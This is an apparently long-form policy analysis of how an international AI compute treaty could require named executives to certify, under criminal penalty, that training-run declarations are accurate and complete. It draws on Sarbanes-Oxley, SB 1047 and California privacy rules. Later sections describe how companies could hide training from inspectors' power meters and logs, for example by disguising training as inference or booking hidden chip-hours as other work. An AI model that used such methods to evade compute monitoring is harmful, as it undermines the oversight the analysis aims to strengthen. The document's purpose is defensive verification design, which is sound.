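# Executive certification of compliance with an international AI agreement under criminal penalty

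## What an AI agreement would ask for, and what a signature adds

Executive certification is meant to make company reports more trustworthy. A named officer signs a statement that a report is true and complete, and commits a crime if they sign it knowing it is false. US law has required this for the accounts of listed companies since 2002. An international agreement limiting AI training could require an executive at each AI developer to certify that the company's reported computing is correct and that the report includes every training run.

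As of December 2026, there is no binding international limit on AI training, although the United States and China have discussed guardrails. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) were still calling in September for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A certificate for AI computing therefore exists only as a design, and the nearest working examples come from other fields.

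### The limits in the 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written article by article. It was produced at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to halt the race towards AI far beyond human ability. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty is missing and describe their numbers as best guesses, but the numbers are still useful because they are concrete enough for someone to certify compliance with them.

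Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and training means adjusting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the count by switching to less precise arithmetic. A training run is any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning a finished model.

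The draft then sets two compute thresholds for training. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP (the ceiling), apart from exceptions that the treaty body may grant for uses such as medical technology. Runs between 10^22 FLOP (the approval threshold) and the ceiling need permission and monitoring. The state must report each one to the treaty body before it starts, with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Models that predate the agreement have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

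The ceiling is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025.

The draft also limits AI chips, which are processors designed mainly for training and running AI models. It measures their capacity against Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, roughly $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must be in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can enter. Each state has 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where it has them, and must update it at least every 90 days.

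Sixteen H100s running at full rated speed would take about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring is therefore too slow to be a practical way of breaking the ceiling, but it can cross the approval threshold in a week or two. For runs between the two limits, the agreement depends a good deal on somebody reporting them.

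### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. It starts with the declaration, a confidential report in which an organisation that owns or uses large-scale AI computing lists its clusters and what it ran on them.

The first task is to check that the declared computing complies with the rules. A company may misdescribe a run, or describe it truthfully and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. The second task is to rule out undeclared computing. A company can hide an extra run on a cluster that inspectors know about, or use a cluster that they don't know exists.

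A certificate would cover both tasks. The officer would certify that the declared figures are correct, for the first task, and that no training run is missing, for the second. The second statement is harder to sign because an officer can check a figure against the logs, but to vouch for completeness she has to know about every cluster the company owns or rents. The regime needs the second statement too, because a violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance of catching it where detection is weakest.

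One proposal has six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. The first uses security features inside the chip, which could log traces of its activity for confidential analysis. The second uses network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips. The third combines analog sensors, such as power meters, with rerunning part of the declared work, to test whether that work matches what the hardware did. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the intelligence agencies of the states involved.

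The technical layers aren't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade them until research makes substantial progress, and the more precise versions of the external devices might require manufacturing and installing millions of units. The personnel layers could start at short notice. They work because secrets are hard to keep in large teams, and AI teams are large. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The personnel layers work less well against a few carefully vetted insiders. They would also weaken if AI took over the engineers' jobs, though Baker and colleagues think some humans could remain, including organisational leaders, who are the people a certificate would bind.

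Most runs in the approval band would also be smaller than anything the six layers are meant to catch. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale computing" to mean thousands of chips running for months. A thousand H100s at half their rated speed perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, which is already over the draft agreement's ceiling.

None of the six layers is an executive certificate, though one would fit naturally beside the personnel layers. The closest thing in Baker and colleagues' list of weaker, supplementary mechanisms is a financial audit, which checks whether an organisation's cash flows add up. The executive summary of an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), lists self-reports, physical inspections, accounting for chip-hours, whistleblowers and interviews, but no signed statement from an executive.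 The draft agreement's articles on training, chips, research and inspections place their duties on states. One of them requires each state to set penalties for prohibited research, and another protects whistleblowers who reveal the "falsification of declarations". None of them identifies a person in the company who is responsible for the declaration.

### The certificate in US financial law

US company law does identify such a person. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires two certificates. The chief executive and the chief financial officer, or whoever does those jobs under another title, must sign both.

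Section 302 applies to annual and quarterly reports. The signers state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to bring important information to their attention. They state that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud involving management. Section 302 sets no prison term of its own.

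Section 906 is shorter and harsher. Its text stands in the US Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2015). A written statement must accompany each periodic report that contains financial statements, certifying that the report fully complies with the securities law's reporting requirements and that it "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's finances. An officer who certifies knowing that the report falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so willfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. (Whether these threats have made accounts more honest is a separate, empirical question.)

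Suppose an implementing law, the national statute that puts the treaty into effect, copied this model for AI. The first advantage over a declaration made only in the company's name would be that a named officer is answerable for it. After a violation, it can be very hard to establish who in a company knew what, but the officer who certified the declaration could not claim that it was someone else's responsibility.

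A signature would also record the officer's statement, on a given date, that the sites listed were all of the company's sites and the runs listed were all of its runs above 10^22 FLOP. The officer would find it much harder to claim later that the company had understood the question differently.

Signing a certificate doesn't by itself create a duty to inquire. The implementing law has to impose one, as section 302 does with its clauses on internal controls. If officers only had to certify compliance "to the best of my knowledge," they would have an incentive to know as little as possible.

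Then there is the crime itself, which a prosecutor could prove without proving that a forbidden run took place. Imagine that an officer certifies a list of sites and leaves out a warehouse with 400 chips in it. Treaty inspectors find the warehouse, but the logs are gone. Nobody can now establish how many FLOP those chips performed or what they trained. The certificate is false all the same, and the case turns mainly on whether the officer knew about the warehouse. (What exactly a prosecutor must show about knowledge depends on how the statute defines the offence.)

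A law could instead punish the forbidden act directly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or circumvent the bill's prohibitions, the same maximum as section 906. Under one of the bill's definitions, superintelligence is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Expert witnesses could argue at length about whether a system meets that definition, whereas criminal courts routinely decide questions such as whether an executive knew about a warehouse.

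A signature does not provide independent evidence of compliance. An officer who tells the truth, one who lies, and an honest one whose staff have deceived her all hand over identical documents. To find out what the chips did, inspectors still need sensors, site visits or informants. The threat of prison deters lying only to the extent that one of these might expose the lie.

Certificates are meant for companies that hide violations from their own government, and they are weaker still if the government is part of the violation. Scher and Thiergart take well-resourced states to be the main threat to an agreement, and Baker and colleagues plan for chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all colluding under a coordinated government effort. A state that runs a secret project will not prosecute the executive who signed a false certificate to hide it. This is probably why researchers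 on verification have given certificates so little attention.

### Signatures and proposals in AI so far

Six AI executives have already signed a document about safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models: internal controls on each model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

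The text creates no new regulatory requirements and states no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to future laws or regulations, and reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

Unlike section 906, the accord carries no penalty, but I think the more basic difference is that the executives signed a promise about future conduct. Breaking a promise doesn't make it a false statement of fact on the day it was signed, so a law against false certificates would apply to very little in the accord, even if Congress attached a prison term. To turn the accord into a certificate, the same executives would have to sign something like "an outside auditor tested these controls between January and June". None of the four layers limits training compute,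 either.

Direct proposals for Sarbanes-Oxley duties in AI are recent and few. The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) objects that developers report on their own capabilities, safety evaluations and readiness for deployment without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation. It proposes personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls, modeled on the 2002 act. The scheme would regulate developers' claims about their products and is not based on a treaty.

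Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues for personal liability more broadly. He invests in Anthropic and xAI and co-founded a supplement company, and he writes that legal responsibility for its product kept him awake. He points out that AI executives can already be held personally liable for misstating revenue to investors, and he wants consequences for leaders who hide problems from regulators or knowingly release seriously risky systems. He leaves open whether those consequences should be civil or criminal. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited a different sanction in Sarbanes-Oxley, the US securities regulator's power to bar people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies.

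Legislative drafts have so far adopted the audit but not the executive's signature. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a US bill for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft agreement's ceiling. Large developers would undergo an independent compliance audit every year and face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Criminal liability would apply only to willful violations of emergency orders, and the summary mentions no certificate by an executive. A transparency proposal from Anthropic comes a little closer, since it would have developers certify that they comply with their own published safety frameworks, but the certification would come from the company, which cannot be imprisoned.

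## Which executives sign

Only an individual can be imprisoned, so the implementing law has to specify who must sign the certification. A company allowed to choose the signer could pick someone junior, or someone who knows too little to be guilty of a crime.

A good certifying officer would know the facts, either first-hand or through records she can check herself. She would have the authority to stop a training run, so that if she discovered a breach she could end it instead of having to choose between lying and resigning. She would also be independent enough to refuse to sign, which depends on who sets her pay, who can dismiss her and how much she gains from the run.

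Few people pass all of these tests. The people who know the chips and jobs in detail are a few levels below the top of a company, while those with authority over a large run are at the top. The people freest to refuse, such as outside directors, have the least contact with the machines. The table applies the tests to seven posts at a large developer. Its entries are judgments about how such companies usually work, not measurements.

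| Officer | Knowledge of the facts | Authority to stop a run | Independence to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Mostly second-hand, but can demand records from every division | Full | High inside the company, though she gains a lot from the run |
| Chief technology officer or head of research | First-hand on which runs exist and why | Usually | Low, since the runs are his own work |
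| Head of compute infrastructure | First-hand on chips, sites and logs; may miss rented chips | Can halt jobs, but usually on orders | Low |
| Chief compliance officer | What other people report | Rarely | Fair if she reports to the board |
| Security chief | First-hand on access and network traffic | Can cut off access in an emergency | Fair |
| General counsel | Contracts and company structure | Can only advise | Fair, but her duty is to the company as client |
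| Board chair | Board papers | Only through the board, and slowly | High if he is an outsider |

### What each officer can know

A chief executive approves the budget for a training run and signs the big contracts, but she relies on others for the FLOP count. Her advantage as a signer is that nobody in the company can refuse her a record, which matters when she certifies that nothing is missing. However, staff learn not to tell her about problems, and if the crime is knowingly signing a false certificate, a prosecutor then has little evidence that she knew.

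The head of research knows what each run is for, which a log may not show, so he is well placed to notice that someone has split a run into pieces, or labelled part of it as testing, to keep each piece under the approval threshold. He is also the person most likely to have ordered the splitting. If the chief executive wanted the run and left nothing in writing, the head of research may take the blame for both of them.

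The head of compute infrastructure runs the clusters and the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, so she can check a FLOP figure herself. She is also the easiest scapegoat, because she is senior enough to sign but more expendable than the chief executive, who can always say that he relied on her numbers.

Her colleagues can also carry out a run without her knowledge. Suppose a product team rents 64 H100 chips from a cloud provider for two weeks. At half their rated speed, the chips would perform about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, almost four times the draft agreement's approval threshold. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the rental would cost roughly $65,000, which a large company could easily pay from a departmental budget. The run would not go through her scheduler, and the chief executive would have no reason to notice the invoice.

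The executives in the other four posts are better suited to checking than signing. A compliance officer depends on what people tell her, and making her the only signer would let the executives who order the training runs avoid signing. (US authorities have fined some compliance officers personally under anti-money-laundering rules.) A security chief can see who logs in to which machines, so he may spot an undeclared cluster, but he doesn't decide what the company trains.

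The general counsel may know of subsidiaries that the engineers have never heard of. But legal privilege keeps many of her conversations with her client out of court, and a prosecutor would want to read a signer's conversations. She would also have to advise the other executives on whether to sign. A board chair from outside the company has little to lose by refusing, but management writes the papers he reads, so he could sign a false certification in good faith.

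### California's Senate Bill 1047

The closest precedent in AI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), provided for one certificate before training and another each year afterwards.

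Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it certified that finding under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to take a list of precautions and certify its compliance annually to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer" had to sign the annual certificate.

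The annual certificate was also under penalty of perjury in the 5 June version. That version did not specify which officer had to sign the certificate required before training.

The phrase "or a more senior" sets a minimum rank and lets the company choose who signs. A chief technology officer would have reasonably good knowledge and authority, but the wording doesn't address independence. The officer had to sign an annual certificate covering the "nature and magnitude" of the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would prove insufficient. Those are largely matters of judgment and less precise than a FLOP count, and it is difficult to prove that somebody knew a judgment was false.

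The threat of perjury was controversial. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury among the points that opponents misrepresented. Perjury in California means wilfully stating something the speaker knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not have been a crime.

Wiener still gave way, and amendments in August replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one (Fortune, 2024). The amendments also changed the "certifications" to "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state's Attorney General, according to the campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

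The version that the Legislature passed at the end of August kept the annual signature and the minimum rank but no longer included a crime. Unlike the June text, it required the statement to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed, the tests that supported the statement and contact details for any outsiders she had relied on. A treaty certificate could carry a criminal penalty and also require such a record, which would help to show what the signer knew.

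Without the criminal penalty, the officer faced little personal risk, because the developer was responsible for submitting the statement. The main civil penalty, up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If a false statement endangered nobody, the Attorney General could still have sought an injunction.

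Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, so the veto isn't much evidence for or against requiring an officer's signature. The amendments are better evidence, because legislators removed the threat of prosecution under pressure but kept the signature requirement.

### California's privacy filings

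California kept the penalty of perjury in its new privacy rules, which the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted in July 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The rules require many businesses to have a cybersecurity audit every year and to certify that it took place. Businesses that do risky things with personal data, such as selling it, must also assess the risks and file a summary. An executive signs both filings under penalty of perjury.

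An earlier draft of the agency's requirements called for a board member to sign the audit certificate, or the highest-ranking executive if the business had no board, as the law firm Kegler Brown explained in *Clarifying CCPA Requirements to Complete Cybersecurity Audits*. After public comments opposed this, the agency instead chose a member of the executive management team who is directly responsible for compliance, has "sufficient knowledge" to provide accurate information and has the authority to submit the filing, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

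The knowledge requirement would suit an AI certificate well. The authority requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only the authority to submit the form, not the authority to stop the activity the form describes. The agency separately requires that the people who approve a risk assessment include someone with the authority to take part in deciding whether the activity goes ahead, but that person need not be the one who files.

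Independence gets attention only on the auditor's side, where the executive must certify that the business made no attempt to influence the auditor's findings.

The agency also narrowed what the executive certifies. Under the draft, she would have certified that she had reviewed, understood and approved all the company's risk assessments. Under the final rules, she attests that the company carried them out and that the information filed is true and correct. The agency kept the penalty of perjury because it expected the threat to deter false or incomplete filings, but that effect has not yet been shown.

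Few people qualify to file. The law firm Baker McKenzie says that executive management teams usually have a dozen members or fewer. An internal auditor has to report to an executive who does not run the cybersecurity programme, so the firm argues that a company auditing itself could not have its security chief file the audit certificate and must use someone else who is responsible for the audit. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would disqualify a head of compute who also supervised the people checking her figures.

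The first filings under California's rule are not due for more than a year, so there is no record yet of how well the rule selects signers. Alston & Bird's *California Raises the Bar* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the first due date for audit certificates, for businesses with more than $100 million in revenue in 2026. Smaller businesses' certificates are due in April 2029 and April 2030. The first filings on risk assessments, covering 2026 and 2027, are also due on 1 April 2028. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues tell clients in *California's Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* that identifying the right officer is "a meaningful undertaking".

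### The responsible officer in environmental permits

An older rule in US water-pollution law depends more on what a person controls. A company that wants a federal permit to discharge pollutants must have a "responsible corporate officer" sign the application. Federal regulations (40 CFR 122.22) define this officer as a president, secretary, treasurer or vice-president in charge of a principal business function, or anyone who makes similar decisions for the company.

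A plant manager can also qualify, but only if she can make the management decisions that govern its operation. She must be able to ensure that systems exist to gather complete and accurate information, and the company must have given her signing authority under its own procedures. The officer may authorise a representative, in writing, to sign routine reports. If responsibility later passes to someone else, the company must file a new authorisation no later than the next report.

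This rule comes closer than California's privacy wording to describing a power to stop a run, and its condition about information systems gives the signer a reason to build them. Applied unchanged to AI, however, it would let the manager of a single data center sign. That works for a discharge permit, which covers a particular facility, but a data center manager could be right about every chip in her building without knowing what the company keeps in a warehouse in the next state.

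### A workable allocation

In one possible design, which is probably the best for a large developer, two executives would sign, each certifying something she has the means to check. The head of compute infrastructure would certify the number of chips at each site and the FLOP used in each listed run. The chief executive would certify that the report is complete across the reporting perimeter, the set of companies, sites and rented chips that the certificate covers.

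The chief executive would need help with her half. Baker McKenzie suggests that executives filing in California collect sub-certifications, internal statements in which managers vouch for their own areas, as companies already do for their accounts. In an AI company, the head of research would list every run his teams had started, and the chief financial officer would list every payment for computing. The payments would reveal the 64 rented chips even if nobody in engineering mentioned them.

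Sub-certifications also let the chief executive blame the people who signed them. The implementing law should therefore specify that sub-certifications don't excuse her if she knew they were false, and should require her to describe how she checked, as the final version of SB 1047 did.

With a strict division of labour, though, a declaration can be false without any executive having knowingly signed a false statement. Suppose the head of compute knows about a secret run and the chief executive does not. The head of compute correctly certifies the figures for the listed runs, and the chief executive certifies that the list is complete, believing that it is. To prevent this, the head of compute should also certify that she knows of no other run, site or rented cluster that belongs on the list.

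None of this makes her independent. The law could help by giving her a direct line to the board's audit committee and the national regulator, and by requiring the company to report her dismissal. It could also make the company register its certifying officers in advance, much as UK banking rules require named senior managers, so that the company could not look for a willing signer the week a certificate is due.

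There are good reasons to have a single signer. Executives can't dispute which of two certificates covers a problem, and treaty inspectors know whom to call. A sole signer also can't tell a jury that the problem was covered by someone else's signature. Under both Californian schemes, one officer signs each filing, and at a developer with forty employees the chief executive may well know every cluster firsthand.

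If the law allows only one signature, it should be the chief executive's, because she can stop a training run and demand the records. But at a large company, she is also the person staff can most easily keep ignorant. Requiring a second signature from the person who reads the logs makes that harder, and at a company that size, this seems to justify some extra argument about who was responsible for what.

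### Vacancies, resignations and refusals

Titles are easy to change, so the law should bind whoever does the job, as sections 302 and 906 do for company accounts. Otherwise a developer could abolish the post of head of compute a month before the certificate was due. If nobody is doing the job, a deputy named in advance could sign. If there is no deputy, the chief executive could sign both parts, which would give her a reason to fill the vacancy quickly.

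Resignation is harder to handle because it is sometimes innocent. A head of compute who leaves three days before the deadline may have discovered an undeclared run or just taken a better job. The law could require a departing officer to certify the period up to her last day or state that she won't. It could also require the company to report the departure within a few days so that inspectors could interview her. Personal liability could also make these posts harder to fill.

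A new head of compute would be signing for months before he arrived. In the California Code of Regulations' *Verification (for Corporation)*, an officer swears that his statements are true of his own knowledge, except those made "on information and belief", which he believes to be true. The new head of compute could use that exception for the earlier months. A law might allow this for one certificate only, so that the company couldn't use it indefinitely.

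An officer who refuses to sign needs a way to report their reasons, such as a confidential statement to the national regulator, filed in place of the certificate. The company could still appoint another signer, but it would have to disclose the refusal, and inspectors would visit sooner than planned. SB 1047's whistleblower rules would have given such an officer some protection, because they counted corporate officers as employees and barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported violations to the Attorney General.

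A refusal to sign shouldn't count as proof of a violation, because officers will sometimes refuse over a missing log or a pay dispute. If every refusal halted all training, an executive with a grievance could use the threat of refusing to force concessions from the company. But a refusal with no consequences would achieve little. An early inspection is a middle course between halting training and doing nothing.

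### Laboratories inside groups and state bodies

Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside Alphabet, which also owns data centers and a cloud business. The head of such a laboratory can vouch for its own runs but may have no right to see what another division trained. The parent company's chief executive should therefore certify completeness for the whole group. The person who controls the clusters should certify the figures, whichever company employs them.

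The California Code of Regulations' *Signatures and Certification* requires an incorporated private college's application to be signed by its chief executive or president and by everyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of its stock. A shareholding test would work badly for AI, because an investor with a 25 percent stake may have no access to the logs and no power over a run. A better test is whether someone controls the chips or the executives.

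A treaty also has to apply in countries that don't use American job titles. Chinese company law requires every company to register a legal representative, a director or manager who acts in its name, but that person may know very little about the company's computing clusters. The agreement would do better to describe the functions whose holders must sign and let each state submit the names.

Existing rules offer precedents for making the head of a state body sign. The college rule requires the signature of a public institution's chief executive or president, and the water-permit rule requires that of a public agency's principal executive officer or a ranking elected official. The director of a government laboratory could sign on the same basis, and a minister could sign the state declaration that includes the laboratory's computing. Inspectors could hold both officials to what they signed,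 but prosecution would depend on the government that employs those officials.

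## What the certificate says

An officer can be guilty of lying only about something she has stated, so the wording of the certificate determines which facts a prosecutor can use. The draft certificate below is original, covers one quarter, and uses the thresholds of the 2025 draft agreement.

1. Schedule A lists every AI chip that the company owned or rented on any day of the quarter, with the dates. It includes chips that were broken, in storage or in transit.
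2. Each chip was at the site shown beside it, except during the moves listed.
3. Schedule B lists every training run above 10^22 FLOP that was under way during the quarter, with the compute it used and the model it started from.
4. Each of those runs had written approval before it started and kept to the terms of that approval, apart from the departures listed.
5. No other run above 10^22 FLOP took place on these chips, or on anyone else's chips for the company, whether a person or a software agent started it.
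6. Schedule C accounts for the quarter's chip-hours. The hours that we cannot explain could have performed at most [number] FLOP.
7. Schedule D lists the checks behind these statements, with their dates, the people who made them and every discrepancy they found.

If two people sign, the head of compute infrastructure would be responsible for the figures in the schedules, and the chief executive for clause 5 and for the word "every" in clauses 1 and 3.

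Clause 1 covers every day of the quarter because a list correct on 31 March would leave out the 64 chips a product team rented for two weeks in February. The clause is also broader than the draft agreement's register, which covers only clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s.

Scher and colleagues count broken and surplus chips as working chips until the treaty body has certified their destruction, and they require 14 days' notice before chips move. Clauses 1 and 2 extend these duties to the company, which could otherwise write off 500 chips as faulty and keep using them.

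An officer can check clause 4 one fact at a time. Under the draft agreement, an approved run may use only techniques on the treaty body's list. The body approves a set of small changes in advance and can also order a pause. The officer can compare the code that ran with the code that inspectors approved, and the time of a pause order with the time the job stopped. The clause allows for departures so that an officer who discovers a problem can disclose it and still sign.

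### Certifying that something did not happen

An officer who certifies that the company trained a certain model in February can cite the job logs and the finished model as evidence. No such record exists for clause 5, and a single job she never heard of would make it false.

Baker and colleagues draw a similar distinction between rules. Inspectors can check that a company ran a workload it was supposed to run by confirming only that one declaration is accurate. To check that it refrained from some kind of AI development, they need to know the total computing used for development and then examine all of it.

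What makes the negative testable is that chips have a limited capacity. Scher and Thiergart describe data centers keeping a registry of what their chips did, letting others verify it, and then showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. This works like an alibi: someone who can account for the whole evening doesn't need separate proof that he stayed away from the bank. For a certificate, the sum is:

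available chip-hours = training + inference + research + idle time + unexplained remainder

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer customers. Research here means experiments and tests too small to need approval.

A company with 50,000 H100-class chips has 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. An invented but plausible Schedule C might divide them as follows.

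| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | How inspectors could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved training | 4.0 | Approval papers, job logs, rerunning parts of the work |
| Inference | 78.0 | Customer requests and bills, rerunning samples |
| Research | 6.6 | Job logs, code, interviews |
| Idle time | 14.0 | Power readings |
| Unexplained remainder | 5.4 | Nothing yet |

The company has explained 95% of its hours, but the 5.4 million unexplained hours could have supplied about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than seven times the ceiling. This estimate assumes that an H100, rated at 989 trillion operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed and so performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

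For a company with 1,000 chips, a 5% remainder would be only about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the ceiling. A percentage limit therefore allows the most unexplained computation at the companies most able to break the agreement, so the law should limit the remainder in FLOP instead. For the larger company, a limit equal to the ceiling would allow about 700,000 unexplained chip-hours, or 0.65% of the total.

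Even that is too loose, because a run can continue from one quarter into the next and use what remains in both. A limit of half the ceiling per quarter, with a separate limit for the year, would be safer. Baker and colleagues also suggest halving thresholds, because a violator could combine a small amount of hidden work on declared chips with a small amount on undeclared ones.

The approval threshold is much harder to protect. At 40% utilization, the full fleet performs 10^22 FLOP in about eight minutes, and a large company is unlikely to account for three months of chip use to within eight minutes of fleet time. Reconciliation could give reasonable protection against a run above the ceiling, but little against one between the threshold and the ceiling.

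The calculation also depends on utilization. Baker and colleagues report that it varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. At 90%, the same remainder could amount to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The law should therefore set a high utilization figure in advance for unexplained hours, since a company hiding a run would have a strong incentive to run it efficiently.

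A company hiding a run would also have no reason to leave the hours unexplained when it could book them as inference. One method that Baker and colleagues describe would make this harder. Inspectors ignore the hours claimed for a job and calculate how many an efficient operator would have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficient utilization)

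Suppose the declared inference should have taken 74 million chip-hours instead of 78 million. Inspectors would add the other 4 million, enough for another 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, to the remainder. An honest company with inefficient software would also fail this test. Baker and colleagues propose using a utilization that companies achieve in practice and helping inefficient operators reach it, but they expect that significant error bars may remain.

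All of this applies only to the chips in Schedule A, so chips in a hidden warehouse are not counted. One possible check is to monitor the national electricity supply. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how far accounting for grid power could limit undeclared training, but it excludes sites that generate their own power.

### What logs and power readings can show

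A scheduler's log records which account started a job, on which chips and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud provider could calculate FLOP from such records. For each job, the provider would multiply a chip's peak speed by its utilization, the active seconds and the number of chips. It would then add up the jobs and compare the total with the hours billed. If nobody measured the utilization, the provider would use a default figure. The logs can't establish what a job computed, and the company controls them, so an engineer can label a training job as an inference test.

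Inspectors can attach a power meter that the company doesn't control, but power is a poor measure of the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, uses per operation. It varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 trillionths of a joule for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on the most demanding numbers. A company can therefore run the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, while its total stays at the level inspectors expect.

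Kimpson and colleagues then calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format. This is an upper bound that real schedules might never reach, but a schedule built to match the expected energy still hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity.

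The bound fell to 0.059 with the most help the study allowed, which included rerunning the declared work under observed conditions. If the same fraction held for the 50,000 H100s, it would be about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the quarter, or 23 times the ceiling. Power readings alone therefore can't support clause 6.

They are better at identifying the kind of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single H200 chip ten million times a second and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of these, a detector built without examples of that disguise caught at least 99% of the training.

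A meter on a whole building is cheaper but gives less detail. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train equally well.

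This evidence applies to clause 5 less well than it seems to. The simulated data center gave 90% of its AI power to one main job. Small training runs used another 5% in total, and they ran in the background whether the main job was training or inference. The detector's task was to identify a data center that had switched its main job to training, but a training run hidden in a 5% remainder would be only about as large as those background runs.

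Idle time is easier to check. The idle A100s drew between 63 and 96 watts, against a rated maximum of 400, so a supposedly idle chip can't run a heavy workload for long without the meter recording the extra power.

Some monitoring depends on a statement from the company. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor trained only on recordings of permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the company secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference recording, the monitor can miss later training. Where inspectors use this method, an officer should also certify what the chips were running during the recording. This statement covers only a few known hours, so she can check it properly.

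### Small experiments, reinforcement learning and old models

The 6.6 million research hours in the example would be enough for about 940 runs just under the approval threshold. The draft agreement's definition of a training run includes a "large-scale hyperparameter search", in which developers try many training settings to find the best. Inspectors might therefore treat the 940 experiments as one search totaling 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the company counts them as separate runs.

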